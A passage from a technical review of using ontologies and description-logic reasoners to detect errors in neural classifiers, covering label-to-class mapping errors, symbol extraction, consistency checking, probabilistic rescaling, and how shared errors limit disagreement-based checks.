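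Recording the wrong relation between a label and a class can lead the reasoner to false conclusions. Mapping "truck" to Vehicle as a broader class loses some detail but adds nothing false, whereas recording the two as equivalent makes the reasoner conclude that every bus is a truck. Another common mistake is to choose a class of the wrong general kind. For example, the WordNet mapping links the adjective "homemade" to Making, which is a process, although the word describes a property of the thing made.

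Álvez and colleagues judged the mapping wrong for at least one of the two word meanings in 58 of their 169 problems, or 34 per cent. It was both correct and precise in only 24, or 14 per cent. Adjectives accounted for many of the errors. Image labels are mostly nouns, and the mapping was wrong in 22 of the sample's 95 noun problems. Since each problem involves two meanings, the error rate for a single noun is probably closer to one in eight.

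No false axiom was found in any of the 82 proofs. In 17 of them, the provers disproved a statement that was supposed to be true. Eight of the 17 had a wrong mapping between WordNet and SUMO, and in the other nine the two classified things differently, as with clouds. An engineer who gets a puzzling alarm should therefore probably check the mapping before rewriting the ontology.

### Automatic mapping and its error rates

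A program can match free-form object names to a fixed vocabulary, as *Open World Scene Graph Generation using Vision Language Models* (2025) describes. The program first converts each name to lowercase, removes punctuation and accepts any exact match with full confidence. It puts each remaining name into the sentence "There is a X in the image", converts the sentence to a vector and compares it with the vectors for the vocabulary. It keeps up to two matches whose similarity scores are within 0.05 of the best score.

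Matching names to the vocabulary is quick, but an exact match on "crane" doesn't determine which kind of crane it is. The cut-off is relative to the best score, so a name always gets at least one match, even if nothing in the vocabulary suits it. If two matches for a name belong to mutually exclusive classes, an engineer can't safely enter both as facts.

Language models are fairly good at judging how two terms are related. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generating Research Topic Ontologies* (2025), the five best models reached F1 scores between 91.5 and 93.5 per cent when sorting pairs of research topics into broader, narrower, same or other. F1 combines precision, the share of a program's answers that are right, with recall, the share of right answers that it finds. The models' most common error was to label a broader or narrower topic as the same. If an ontology treats both "bus"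 and "truck" as the same as "vehicle", a reasoner will conclude that buses are trucks. All five models made this error on some of the same pairs, so a vote among them would not have caught it there.

Choosing a class is harder, at least for small models. *When Does Bigger Help?* (2026) tested how well models assign terms to types in medical ontologies. On an ontology of emotions, the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 found every correct assignment, but three-quarters of the assignments it proposed were wrong. On an ontology of biomedical investigations, about 91 per cent of its proposed assignments were wrong. The 2-billion-parameter version had identical scores. Larger models did better, though models of around 27 billion parameters often beat much larger ones that activate only part of their network at a time.

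Language models are particularly unreliable at supplying an ontology's numerical identifiers. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave the right identifier for 17.8 per cent of cell-part terms and 8.8 per cent of terms for human traits and symptoms. Llama 3.1 405B scored 16.7 and 9.3 per cent. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but there is little reason to rely on a model's memory when an ordinary program can look identifiers up in the ontology's files.

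Automatically placing terms under an upper ontology can be much less accurate when the training data doesn't cover their subject. Lopes and colleagues turned written definitions into vectors and gave each term the BFO class most common among its nearest neighbours. When they tested the method on a random fifth of the terms, held back from training, it correctly classified 98 per cent of independent continuants and 96 per cent of processes. But when they removed a whole chemistry ontology from the training data, it misclassified most of that ontology's independent continuants as processes. Its earlier success had relied on neighbours from the same ontology. *Cross-Domain Classification of Domain Entities into Top-Level Ontology*, which covered 81 ontologies in 12 fields, offers similar evidence. Lopes and colleagues report that its average F-score across fields was 62 per cent.

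Everyday labels such as "road" are probably easier to map than chemical terms. Still, a mapping error affects every picture with that label, unlike an occasional detector error. A system with 300 labels needs 300 mapping decisions, which a person can review once, so mapping errors take little work to prevent.

### Where the facts come from

The other half of the job is symbol extraction, where the main question is whether the reasoner can get any information about the case independently of the classifier.

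| Source of facts | Independent of the classifier? | What happens when it misses an object |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | Yes, if the annotators don't see the classifier's label | The reasoner has no fact, or a false one if it treats the list as complete |
| Separate object detector | Partly, depending on its training data and any shared layers | The same, and the classifier may be struggling with the same picture |
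| Other sensors | Largely, for whatever they measure | There may be a gap in the readings, or a reading of whatever is behind the object |
| The classifier's own features | No | The extractor may record the object as absent, which is a false fact |

People are the most independent source, but they make mistakes too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports on a relabelling of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which raters accepted none of the proposed labels for 6 per cent of the validation images. The figure was 39 per cent for those that also appear in ImageNet-Hard, a set chosen because its images are difficult for classifiers. Some of these images may have no good label. Even so, human labels seem least dependable on these difficult images, where a check would be most useful.

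A separate detector can process every new picture, but its output needs checking. In *A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (2026), a person examined about 4,000 machine-made object labels on 100 images and judged 71.8 per cent correct. A method that proposed few objects was right 84.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.6 per cent for one that proposed many. For a reliability check, I'd usually favour the first method. It misses more objects, but a missed error is usually a smaller problem than a false alarm on a correct label.

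An engineer could also ask a vision-language model to describe the picture and take the facts from its description. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) distinguishes two errors a model can make here. It may misidentify something, as when a Gemini model mistook a lamp for a second gun, or it may recognise something but leave it out, as when an older model detected people in a scene but didn't mention them. Recent models rarely made the second error, but a description still doesn't include everything in the picture, so an engineer shouldn't treat anything it leaves out as absent.

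Which network supplies the facts also matters. VIStology, a company that builds ontology-based systems, describes a 2022 project for the US Army in which a network detected objects in infrared video and a reasoner suppressed the network's false alarms. The network output boxes and confidence scores but no class labels. The reasoner therefore started from the detections it was judging, and was independent of the network only to the extent that it had other evidence. The company's account gives no accuracy figures.

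Other sensors can supply facts that depend less on the classifier. Alirezaie and colleagues list several that could help tell water from a road in shadow, including radar, near-infrared cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A height measurement, for example, doesn't depend on how dark the image is. But many satellite images have only colour channels, so the team did without these sensors. Their reasoner uses the shapes and positions of regions in the classifier's output, so if the classifier draws a building in the wrong place, the reasoner starts from the same mistake.

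The classifier's internal features are the most convenient source of facts for the reasoner, but the least independent. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained three neural classifiers to recognise types of toy train in synthetic images, then trained small "mapping networks" to read concepts, such as "has a freight wagon", from each classifier's activations. With 800 training examples, the mapping networks identified the four concepts selected for each classifier with roughly 93 to 99 per cent accuracy.

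These concepts mattered to the classifier's task. Concepts that didn't matter were generally harder to extract, and "has an open-roof car", which was irrelevant to all three networks, could not be extracted from any of them. This is a problem when the goal is to check a classifier rather than explain it. If a classifier has learned to ignore ceilings, its activations may contain little information about them, and the reasoner needs that information to catch the warehouse error.

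A missed concept also does more harm in this design. When a mapping network doesn't find a passenger train in image i1, the system records as a fact that the image doesn't show one, written ¬PassengerTrain(i1). Under the open-world assumption, omitting that fact would have left open whether the image shows one. An engineer can reduce this risk by recording an absence only when the extractor is very confident.

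### Right answers from wrong symbols

It is tempting to judge extraction by whether the final verdicts are right. Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, show why this can mislead. They study systems in which a network reads an input x, a function turns the network's numbers into symbols, and a program computes an answer from the symbols. If s(x) stands for the symbols the system extracts, α(x) for the true symbols, p for the program and o(x) for the correct answer, then:

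- the system is symbol correct on x if s(x) = α(x)
- it is output correct on x if p(s(x)) = o(x)

If the program is sound, so that p(α(x)) = o(x), correct symbols guarantee a correct answer, but a correct answer does not guarantee that the symbols were correct. For example, a system that adds a handwritten 3 and 5 but reads them as 4 and 4 still answers 8. If an engineer replaces addition with subtraction, the same misreading gives 0 instead of −2.

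In a more extreme example, the program reports whether two handwritten bits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right. Training it on more answers can't fix this, because the correct and swapped readings fit them equally well. Bembenek and Murray conclude that training on final answers alone cannot, in general, guarantee correct symbols. A parallel reasoner can avoid this problem if its extractor learns from labelled objects, but judging the extractor only by the reasoner's verdicts brings the problem back.

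In the warehouse case, an extractor might mistake a row of hanging lamps for a ceiling. If the picture was taken indoors, the reasoner would still be right to reject "outdoor warehouse", and the mistake would only show up later, in a picture of a yard with lamps strung across it. Similarly, in the SUMO tests, Álvez and colleagues judged the mapping incorrect in 14 of the 65 problems where the provers reached the expected answer.

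Extraction errors also add up across a rule. Suppose a rule applies only if a picture contains a shelf, a forklift and a loading dock, and the detector gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all three right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73 per cent, however sound the logic. With five objects it falls to 59 per cent. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a dark picture makes everything harder to see. Depending on how far they coincide, the figure for three objects could be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent. And if each required fact were right only 71.8 per cent of the time, the rate for the machine-made labels above, three independent facts would all be right in just 37 per cent of cases.

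The risk of error also depends on the form of the rule. If a rule needs only one window and the picture has three, each with a 90 per cent chance of detection, the detector will find at least one in 99.9 per cent of cases, again assuming independence. A rule that forbids something is more fragile when there are many objects, because a single false detection can trigger it. If a rule forbids ceilings in an outdoor warehouse, and the picture contains ten objects that the detector each has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking for a ceiling, the reasoner has nearly a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting the label.

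## How the reasoner reaches a verdict

A program uses the ontology and the facts about a case to produce a result that an engineer can compare with the classifier's label. It can test whether a class expression, such as one DL-Learner found, is true of the case. It can check whether the label contradicts the axioms. Or it can recalculate the classifier's confidence in each label after ruling out impossible combinations.

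### Testing a class expression

The basic test is called instance checking. An individual a is an instance of a class A if A(a) is true in every situation that fits the knowledge base K, written K ⊨ A(a).

Longato, Huitzil and Peñaloza, in *DeepEL*, describe a standard procedure for EL, a small description logic that has "and" and "at least one" but no "not", "or" or "every". The program starts with the recorded facts and keeps adding whatever follows from the axioms until nothing new appears. Suppose photo1 contains r1, r1 is a road, and the axioms are:

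Road ⊑ LandTransitway

∃contains.LandTransitway ⊑ OutdoorWarehouse

The program adds LandTransitway(r1), then OutdoorWarehouse(photo1), and stops. This is fast even with large ontologies. But the second axiom is one of DL-Learner's expressions turned into a rule, and with it the program would classify any street scene as an outdoor warehouse.

If the program stops without adding a label, the label may still be correct, because the list of objects may be incomplete. An expression that requires something, such as a road, can therefore support a label, but it can't raise an alarm without a further axiom, such as that no picture is both an indoor and an outdoor warehouse. Prohibitions, such as "contains no ceiling", are usually more useful for raising alarms.

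### Checking a label for contradictions

To check a label, the program adds it to the knowledge base as if it were a fact and looks for a contradiction. EL⊥, a slight extension of EL, has a symbol ⊥ for the class that can have no members. It can express the warehouse rule as

OutdoorWarehouse ⊓ ∃contains.Ceiling ⊑ ⊥

which is the earlier axiom in another form. If photo1 contains a ceiling, adding the label "outdoor warehouse" puts photo1 in the empty class, and the reasoner reports a contradiction.

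The program must then remove the label before it tests another. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a reasoner that kept the label could derive "indoor warehouse", "beach" and anything else.

### The satellite-image system

Unlike the warehouse experiments, the system that Alirezaie and colleagues built in 2018 included a trained classifier that made real mistakes. The classifier labelled every pixel of a colour satellite image of central Stockholm as vegetation, road, building, water or railroad, with each pixel covering half a metre. The half of the image kept for testing yielded about 32,000 regions.

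The reasoner did not search these regions for errors. A second neural network did. The team trained it on correct label maps from the Swedish mapping authority, and its task was to compress each map and then rebuild it. It never received the photographs. Because it had learned which arrangements of labels are usual, it rebuilt usual arrangements well and strange ones badly. If x is the classifier's map and x̂ the rebuilt version, the reconstruction error is

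(x − x̂)²

and a high value marks a region as suspect. The team gave this network five layers, since a shallow one could simply copy any map pixel by pixel, mistakes included.

They took the 100 most suspect regions and used RCC-8, the Region Connection Calculus, to work out how each related to its neighbours. RCC-8 describes positions in words rather than measurements, and any two regions stand in exactly one of its eight relations.

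| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | They share no point | Buildings on opposite sides of a street |
| Externally connected | They touch only at the edge | A house and its garden |
| Partially overlapping | They share some area, but neither contains the other | A bridge and a river |
| Equal | They cover the same area | A park and the lawn that fills it |
| Tangential proper part | One lies inside the other and touches its edge | A flower bed along the edge of a park |
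| Non-tangential proper part | One lies inside the other, away from its edge | A pond in the middle of a park |

The remaining two relations are the last two in the table seen from the larger region, as in "the park contains the pond". A geometry program calculated the relations from the outlines of the regions, with these results:

| Neighbour | Suspect regions that touch it | Suspect regions that partially overlap it |
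|---|---|---|
| Building | 89 | 5 |
| Road | 41 | 0 |
| Water | 19 | 1 |

Touching a building was the most common relation, so the team queried OntoCity for things that touch a building, or ∃externallyConnected.Building. Three of its axioms, slightly simplified, matter here:

Building ⊑ NonFlatRegion

externallyConnected ⊑ intersects

Shadow ⊑ ∃intersects.NonFlatRegion

The first two statements imply that anything that touches a building intersects something that isn't flat. The third makes this a condition for being a shadow, and the query returned "shadow".

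This fits the team's examples, in which the classifier labelled dark patches beside buildings as water or railroad. In one, a shadow seems to cut a road in two, and such shadows may also explain why so many suspect regions touch roads.

The neural network had raised all 100 alarms before the reasoner ran, and the reasoner only supplied an explanation for them. The study therefore gives no evidence of how many errors a reasoner can detect. The explanation is also hard to compare with the classifier's output, because "shadow" is not one of the classifier's five labels. A shadow can fall on a road, a lawn or a railroad, so knowing that a patch is in shadow doesn't determine its correct label. The team left correction for later work and did not feed the reasoner's findings back to the classifier.

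### How strong the shadow inference is

Like the warehouse axiom, the axiom about shadows holds in only one direction. Deducing "shadow" would require the reverse axiom, ∃intersects.NonFlatRegion ⊑ Shadow, which would classify every pavement and front garden as a shadow. The answer is better understood as a possible explanation that fits the evidence.

The reasoner also gave one explanation for the whole group, based on the most common relation, although 11 of the 100 regions did not touch a building. The 89 that did are hard to interpret because Alirezaie and colleagues do not report how many of the other 31,900 or so regions touch a building. In a city centre most of them could, and then touching a building would hardly distinguish the errors from the other regions. They also do not say how many of the 100 regions really had wrong labels, although they had the official map to check against.

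*Neuro-Symbolic Spatio-Temporal Reasoning* points out that a dark region beside a tall building may really be water, but the system would call it a shadow every time because it treats its knowledge base as expert knowledge that nobody corrects. This is partly self-criticism, since Alirezaie and Sioutis worked on both the paper and the system. They and their co-authors add that a poor image can lead the system to misjudge how regions relate. For example, a quay one metre wide is only two pixels across in the Stockholm image, so a small labelling error could make a canal appear to touch a building.

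Knowing the sun's position would help the reasoner tell shadows from other dark patches, but OntoCity doesn't represent it. In a picture taken around midday in Stockholm, for example, shadows fall to the north, so a dark patch on the south side of a building is probably something else.

### A consistent map can still be wrong

In 2019, Alirezaie and colleagues added seven constraints for the areas they studied in Stockholm and in Boden, a small city in northern Sweden:

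1. Every building touches a road or an area of vegetation.
2. No building intersects a railroad.
3. No building touches water.
4. No building touches a railroad.
5. No road contains a building.
6. No building contains a road.
7. No railroad intersects water.

The fourth constraint adds nothing to the second, because touching counts as intersecting. But together the constraints let the reasoner reject labels, which the shadow query could not do. If constraint 3 is true, the objection about water no longer holds, since a dark patch that touches a building can't be water. That is a risky assumption for a city built on islands, where a single boathouse would be an exception.

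By then the team had dropped the second network and treated a region as suspect if the classifier's own certainty was below 70 per cent. In Boden, they counted 164 cases in which a building touched a suspect region. The reasoner found a constraint violation in 67 of these and inferred a shadow in the other 97. So it apparently treated an uncertain region beside a building as a shadow if the region violated no constraint, even if the classifier's label was right.

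Passing all seven constraints is weak evidence that a label is correct. Suppose the classifier labels a lane beside a house as vegetation. Constraint 1 allows a road or vegetation next to a building, and no other constraint involves vegetation, so the reasoner finds nothing wrong. The reasoner can sometimes detect the opposite mistake. If the classifier labels a courtyard garden as road, the label violates constraint 6 because a building now contains a road.

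Confusing roads with vegetation is also fairly common. Even after retraining, the Stockholm classifier labelled 7.4 per cent of road as vegetation and 12.9 per cent of vegetation as road.

All seven constraints concern buildings or railroads, so a map with neither can't violate any of them. If a classifier labelled the whole Stockholm test area as vegetation, the reasoner would report the map as fully consistent, even though only 18.2 per cent of it would be correct.

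Constraint 1 is weaker than it looks for another reason. If a building's only recorded neighbours are other buildings, an open-world reasoner reports no violation, because the building could also border a road that nobody recorded.

### Weighing the classifier's confidences

A contradiction check treats a label that barely outscored the alternatives the same as one scored at 0.99. Longato and colleagues designed DeepEL, published in 2026, to use the scores as well. In their example, a classifier reads two handwritten digits. It gives the left digit probabilities of 0.35 for 1, 0.20 for 4 and 0.45 for 7, and the right digit 0.6 for 8 and 0.4 for 3. Multiplying one probability from each digit gives the probability of that pair, assuming the two readings are independent.

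| Left digit | Right digit is 8 | Right digit is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 (excluded) | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.08 (excluded) |
| 7 | 0.27 (excluded) | 0.18 |

The knowledge base states that the digits are both odd or both even, which excludes three pairs with a total probability of 0.56. DeepEL drops these and divides the others by the remaining 0.44, so that they again add up to one. The probability that the left digit is odd becomes

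(0.14 + 0.18) / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

down from 0.80. The effect on the right digit is larger. The classifier preferred 8, at 0.6, but the most likely reading is now 3, also at about 0.73. The rule has reversed a label without any change to the classifier.

Whether this helps depends on how accurate the classifier's scores are. Suppose the digits are really 7 and 3, but the classifier is overconfident and gives the right digit a 0.99 probability of being 8 and 0.01 of being 3. The odd pairs then have a total probability of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, and the even pair has 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198. After rescaling, the left digit has a probability of about 0.96 of being even, so its label changes from 7 to 4, and both labels are now wrong but consistent with each other.

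Longato and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier's scores seldom behave like probabilities. A system can instead give each combination the lowest score in it, and each conclusion the highest score among the combinations that support it. This is quicker to compute, but the results aren't probabilities, and an overconfident score can still mislead.

Rescaling also hides how much probability the system excluded, which here is 0.56. This amount measures how strongly the classifier's readings conflict with the knowledge base, so a reliability check could raise an alarm whenever it is high. If a system reports only the rescaled numbers, a case in which it excluded 99 per cent of the probability can look as certain as one in which it excluded nothing.

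The researchers tested DeepEL on 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of mammal. Small networks detected attributes such as "ground" and "quadrupedal", and the reasoner combined them using axioms such as

Ground ⊓ Quadrupedal ⊑ Terrestrial

Accuracy on the five tasks ranged from 96.8 to 99.1 per cent when the networks were trained in advance and then left unchanged, and from 96.7 to 99.1 per cent when they were trained through the reasoner.

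These results show that DeepEL is good at deriving new labels, but they don't show that it catches errors. None of the axioms published for the animal tasks makes any combination of attributes impossible, so there were no contradictions to find. The dataset also assigns attributes to species rather than to individual photographs. If a network mistakes one species for another, it may get a whole set of attributes wrong, but those attributes will still be consistent with each other because they fit a real animal.

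### Joining several classifiers to an ontology

A hospital might have separate classifiers for whether a patient is male, pregnant or diabetic. *Foundations of Formal Reasoning over Knowledge Bases Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Knowledge* (Cima, Console and Papi, 2026) connects such classifiers to an ontology to form a "hybrid knowledge base". Each class in the ontology has a classifier that determines which inputs belong to it, and each relation has one that does the same for pairs of inputs. The ontology's axioms, such as a rule that no pregnant patient is male, then apply to the results.

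If the classifiers label the same patient record as both pregnant and male, the system discards the record. Formally, it treats that combination of measurements as one that no real patient has. But when the record comes from a real patient, a classifier error is a much more likely explanation for the contradiction. As a reliability check, discarding the record signals an error but doesn't identify which label is wrong.

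Contradictions about relations are harder to resolve. Suppose an axiom says that compatible blood donors must have compatible blood types, and the classifiers label patients A and B as compatible donors but give them incompatible types. Papi explains in *Integrating and Reasoning with Data-Induced Information* that discarding either patient removes the contradiction, and that there may be no reason to prefer one. The same problem arises in a satellite image when a building touches water, since either label could be wrong.

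The framework offers two cautious responses. It can accept only the conclusions that hold regardless of which patient it discards, or it can discard both. If a third patient, C, can donate to both A and B, the framework can still conclude that C can donate to someone under the first approach, but not under the second, which removes both recipients.

A hybrid knowledge base covers every possible input, while the other methods here check one case at a time. An engineer could use it before deployment to check whether at least one input satisfies the axioms. In a small university example from Cima and colleagues, the classifiers use two yes-or-no attributes, and all four possible inputs lead to contradictions. This shows that the classifiers and the ontology can't work together, whereas failures in a few test cases might look like bad luck.

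Reasoning about every input takes a lot of computation. For the ontologies and neural networks studied, the computation needed to accept only conclusions that hold under every minimal way of discarding inputs can grow exponentially or worse. Less is needed if the axioms don't mention relations, but such axioms couldn't express any of the seven constraints on buildings and railroads. Papi reports that in preliminary tests, a version with relations handled moderately sized datasets and one without them handled much larger ones.

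Neither paper measures how many classifier errors the method finds. The framework also assumes that the ontology contains no errors. It uses only yes-or-no outputs, so it checks for contradictions without weighing confidences; adding probabilities is future work.

### Compiling the ontology into a circuit

Reasoning can be slow because the program searches for contradictions again for each case. In *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026) do most of this work in advance by converting the ontology into a circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications. An engineer enters a 1 or a 0 for each statement about a case, and the circuit returns 1 if the statements are consistent with the ontology and 0 otherwise.

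The circuit can also take probabilities as input. In one example, only artists can influence artists, and a record label is not an artist. A network reads a text and gives a probability of 0.34 that the label Dischord Records influenced the band The Smiths. Because Dischord is already known to be a record label, the circuit returns 0.66 as the probability that the extracted information is consistent.

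On a graphics processor, the circuit was up to nearly a thousand times faster than two standard reasoners, including Pellet, which was used for the shadow query. The comparison isn't quite even, because the standard reasoners handle richer languages. The advantage appeared only with large amounts of data. With fewer than 10,000 individuals, all three took under a second, so someone checking single photographs would gain little. The main limit is compilation, which becomes difficult as the ontology grows.

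The team then tested how often neural networks produce labels that fit an ontology. They used four artificial datasets, in which a network had to classify two individuals and identify the relations between them. An ordinary network was consistent in 30.7 per cent of cases on its best dataset, or about one in three, and in only 0.7 per cent on its worst. The results on one dataset show how far consistency and correctness can differ:

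| Method | Consistent with the ontology | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 29.1% | 13.4% |
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 3.0% |
| Semantic loss, strongest setting | 99.3% | 13.2% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 21.9% |

DeepProbLog, the logic-programming system on which DeepEL runs, never contradicted the ontology here, but it got every label right in only 3 per cent of cases. Semantic loss, which penalises the network during training for giving probability to inconsistent labels, more than tripled consistency but left correctness almost unchanged. A semantic probabilistic layer replaces the network's last step with the circuit, so the network can produce only consistent labels. This layer also improved correctness on all four datasets.

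Lazzari and colleagues report that, on two of the datasets, the ordinary network got all labels right more often than its labels were consistent with the ontology, for example in 6.1 per cent of cases against 0.7 per cent. This should be impossible if the correct labels always fit the ontology, unless the two measures count different things. These figures need checking, and they can't show how much more reliable a label is once it has passed the consistency test.

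### Which methods work on a frozen classifier

A frozen classifier is one whose weights no longer change. A check that works on a frozen classifier can be added to an existing system, and its verdicts don't affect the labels it judges.

| Method | Frozen classifier? | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a class expression | Yes | None for the classifier, but a program may have to learn the expression |
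| OntoCity with a second network (2018) | Yes | The second network needs correct label maps |
| DeepEL | Yes | Optional |
| Hybrid knowledge base | Yes | None beyond the original classifiers |
| Compiled circuit used as a checker | Yes | None |
| Semantic loss | No | The classifier trains with the penalty |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | No | The network learns to set the circuit's parameters |

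Keeping the classifier frozen also makes it easier to change the rules. Longato and colleagues give the example of the Red List of threatened species, which changes every year. A network trained to label photographs by level of threat would need retraining after each update. If the network only identifies the species, an engineer can update the axioms without retraining it.

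## Detecting errors from disagreement

Suppose a classifier has put 1,000 images in one class, and 900 of them belong there. A reasoner also labels each image, and the system raises an alarm whenever the two labels differ. The reasoner is right on 800 images, so it is less accurate than the classifier, but it may still be a useful check, depending on which 200 images it gets wrong.

### The same accuracy with two patterns of error

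If the reasoner's errors are independent of the classifier's, it is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the classifier is. It is right on 720 of the 900 cases the classifier labels correctly and on 80 of the 100 it mislabels. Both are wrong on the remaining 20. If the reasoner repeats the classifier's wrong label on 10 of these and gives a different wrong label on the other 10, the 10 disagreements still raise an alarm.

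Now suppose that the reasoner and the classifier tend to fail on the same images. The reasoner still labels 800 images correctly, but these include only 30 of the 100 images the classifier gets wrong. On another 50 of those 100, it gives the same wrong label as the classifier.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on wrong labels | 90 | 50 |
| Alarms on correct labels | 180 | 130 |
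| All alarms | 270 | 180 |
| Images on which the two agree | 730 | 820 |
| Agreed labels that are right | 98.6% | 93.9% |

If the errors are independent, only 10 of the 730 agreed labels are wrong, so agreement is strong evidence that a label is right, but someone has to review 270 images to find 90 errors. If the errors are shared, half of the classifier's mistakes go undetected, and agreement raises the chance that a label is right only from 90 to 93.9 per cent.

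The second reasoner misses five times as many errors as the first, but an engineer who watched only the alarms would probably prefer it. It agrees with the classifier more often, on 82 per cent of images rather than 73, and people spend less time on reviews. Neither these figures nor the reviews reveal the difference in missed errors, because those errors are all among the images on which the reasoner and classifier agree. To detect it, someone also has to check a random sample of those images. A sample of 100 would contain, on average, about one error for the first reasoner and six for the second.

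Disagreement catches fewer errors when there are only two possible labels, because a classifier and reasoner that are both wrong must give the same label. All 20 joint failures in the first version would then raise no alarm, and 97.3 per cent of the agreed labels would be correct.

### Precision gained and recall lost

The simplest response to an alarm is to withdraw the label and leave the image unclassified. Precision (the share of labels for a class that are correct) should then rise, while recall (the share of images in that class that the classifier finds) can only fall or stay the same.

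Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, give exact formulas for both changes. They write about any "metacognitive condition", meaning a sign that a model may be wrong, and disagreement with a reasoner is one such sign. In simpler notation than theirs, let

- P be the precision before any label is withdrawn
- R be the recall before any label is withdrawn
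- a be the share of the class's labels that raise an alarm
- e be the share of those alarms that are real, meaning that the label is wrong.

Then

gain in precision = a / (1 − a) × (e − (1 − P))

loss of recall = (1 − e) × a × R / P

In the precision formula, 1 − P is the classifier's ordinary error rate, so the term in brackets is how much more often a flagged label is wrong than a typical one. The fraction a / (1 − a) is the ratio of withdrawn labels to kept labels. In the recall formula, (1 − e) × a is the share of all labels that are correct but withdrawn. Dividing by P gives the share of correct labels that are withdrawn, and multiplying that by R gives the change in recall.

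For the reasoner with independent errors, P is 0.9, a is 0.27 and e is one third, so

gain in precision = 0.27 / 0.73 × (1/3 − 0.1) ≈ 0.086

or 8.6 percentage points, which takes precision from 90 to 98.6 per cent, as in the table. The loss of recall is 2/3 × 0.27 × R / 0.9, or 0.2R, a fifth of its original value. A direct count gives the same answer, since the system withdraws 180 of the 900 correct labels. If 1,200 images really belonged to the class, recall would fall from 75 to 60 per cent.

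Neither formula requires the classifier and reasoner to fail independently. Both follow from counting the labels that remain, so they also hold for the second reasoner, where precision rises by 3.9 points and recall falls by 14.4 per cent of its original value. Whether the classifier and reasoner fail independently affects the result only through a and e. An engineer can observe a in daily use, but measuring e requires labelled cases, and e may differ on new images.

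The precision formula also shows how accurate the alarms must be. Shakarian and colleagues prove that withdrawing flagged labels raises or maintains precision exactly when those labels are wrong at least as often as the classifier's labels overall. In the example, at least one alarm in ten must be real. If only 27 of the 270 alarms were real, the system would withdraw 243 correct labels and precision would stay at 90 per cent, because the remaining 730 labels would include 73 errors.

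A further result limits how much a cautious check can do. If the alarms meet that standard, the share of all labels that they flag can't exceed the share of wrong labels that they flag. A rule that fires on only 5 per cent of the errors therefore fires on at most 5 per cent of the class, and leaves precision nearly where it was. (A separate theorem in the same paper covers when relabelling lowers precision.)

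### Why independent errors can't be presumed

A classifier learns from examples and a reasoner applies axioms that people wrote, but they may still fail on the same cases. A similar problem arises in N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter compares their outputs. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 used two such programs and disconnected if their outputs differed for too long. Engineers who calculated the reliability of such systems often assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

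Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested that assumption in the 1980s. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted only programs that passed 200 tests. They then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

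The programs were very reliable individually: six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some pairs of versions shared many more failures than average. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would most likely have had no failures in common.

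The shared faults arose because programmers misunderstood the same things. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when arithmetic precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes on the same parts.

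Knight and Leveson counted a failure when any of 241 results was wrong, so two versions that failed together may have given different wrong answers, and comparing them might have caught some of these failures. They say that the result may not extend to other applications and doesn't mean comparing programs is useless. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no feasible experiment could establish that versions fail independently.

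A neural network and a description-logic reasoner differ more from each other than the 27 Pascal programs written to one specification did, so they may well share fewer errors. But the experiment with those programs shows that building systems separately does not guarantee independent errors. The network and the reasoner still receive the same images, and both may fail on the harder ones.

The two systems can share errors simply because some images are hard for both. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 images are easy and 200 are hard, perhaps because they are dark. The classifier mislabels 20 of the easy images and 80 of the hard ones. The reasoner is right on 90 per cent of the easy images and 40 per cent of the hard ones, or 800 in all. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the reasoner is right on only 18 + 32 = 50 of the classifier's 100 mistakes, instead of the 80 expected if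 their errors were independent across all the images. A sensor that works in the dark would help here, but a better axiom about ceilings probably wouldn't.

### Calling the reasoner only when the classifier is unsure

Running a reasoner on every image takes time and produces many false alarms. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) proposes, for automated driving, running it only when it seems necessary. The proposal is based on the idea from psychology that people mostly rely on quick impressions and reason slowly when an impression seems doubtful.

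In this design, a neural network classifies the object first. If its confidence is too low and there is time, a reasoner considers other possible labels and uses yes-or-no questions about the image to decide between them. For a person walking beside a bicycle, the network might give "cyclist" a probability of 0.55, "pedestrian" 0.40 and "car" 0.05, which is uncertain enough to call the reasoner. If there is no time, the self-driving car can choose an action that would be safe for both a cyclist and a pedestrian.

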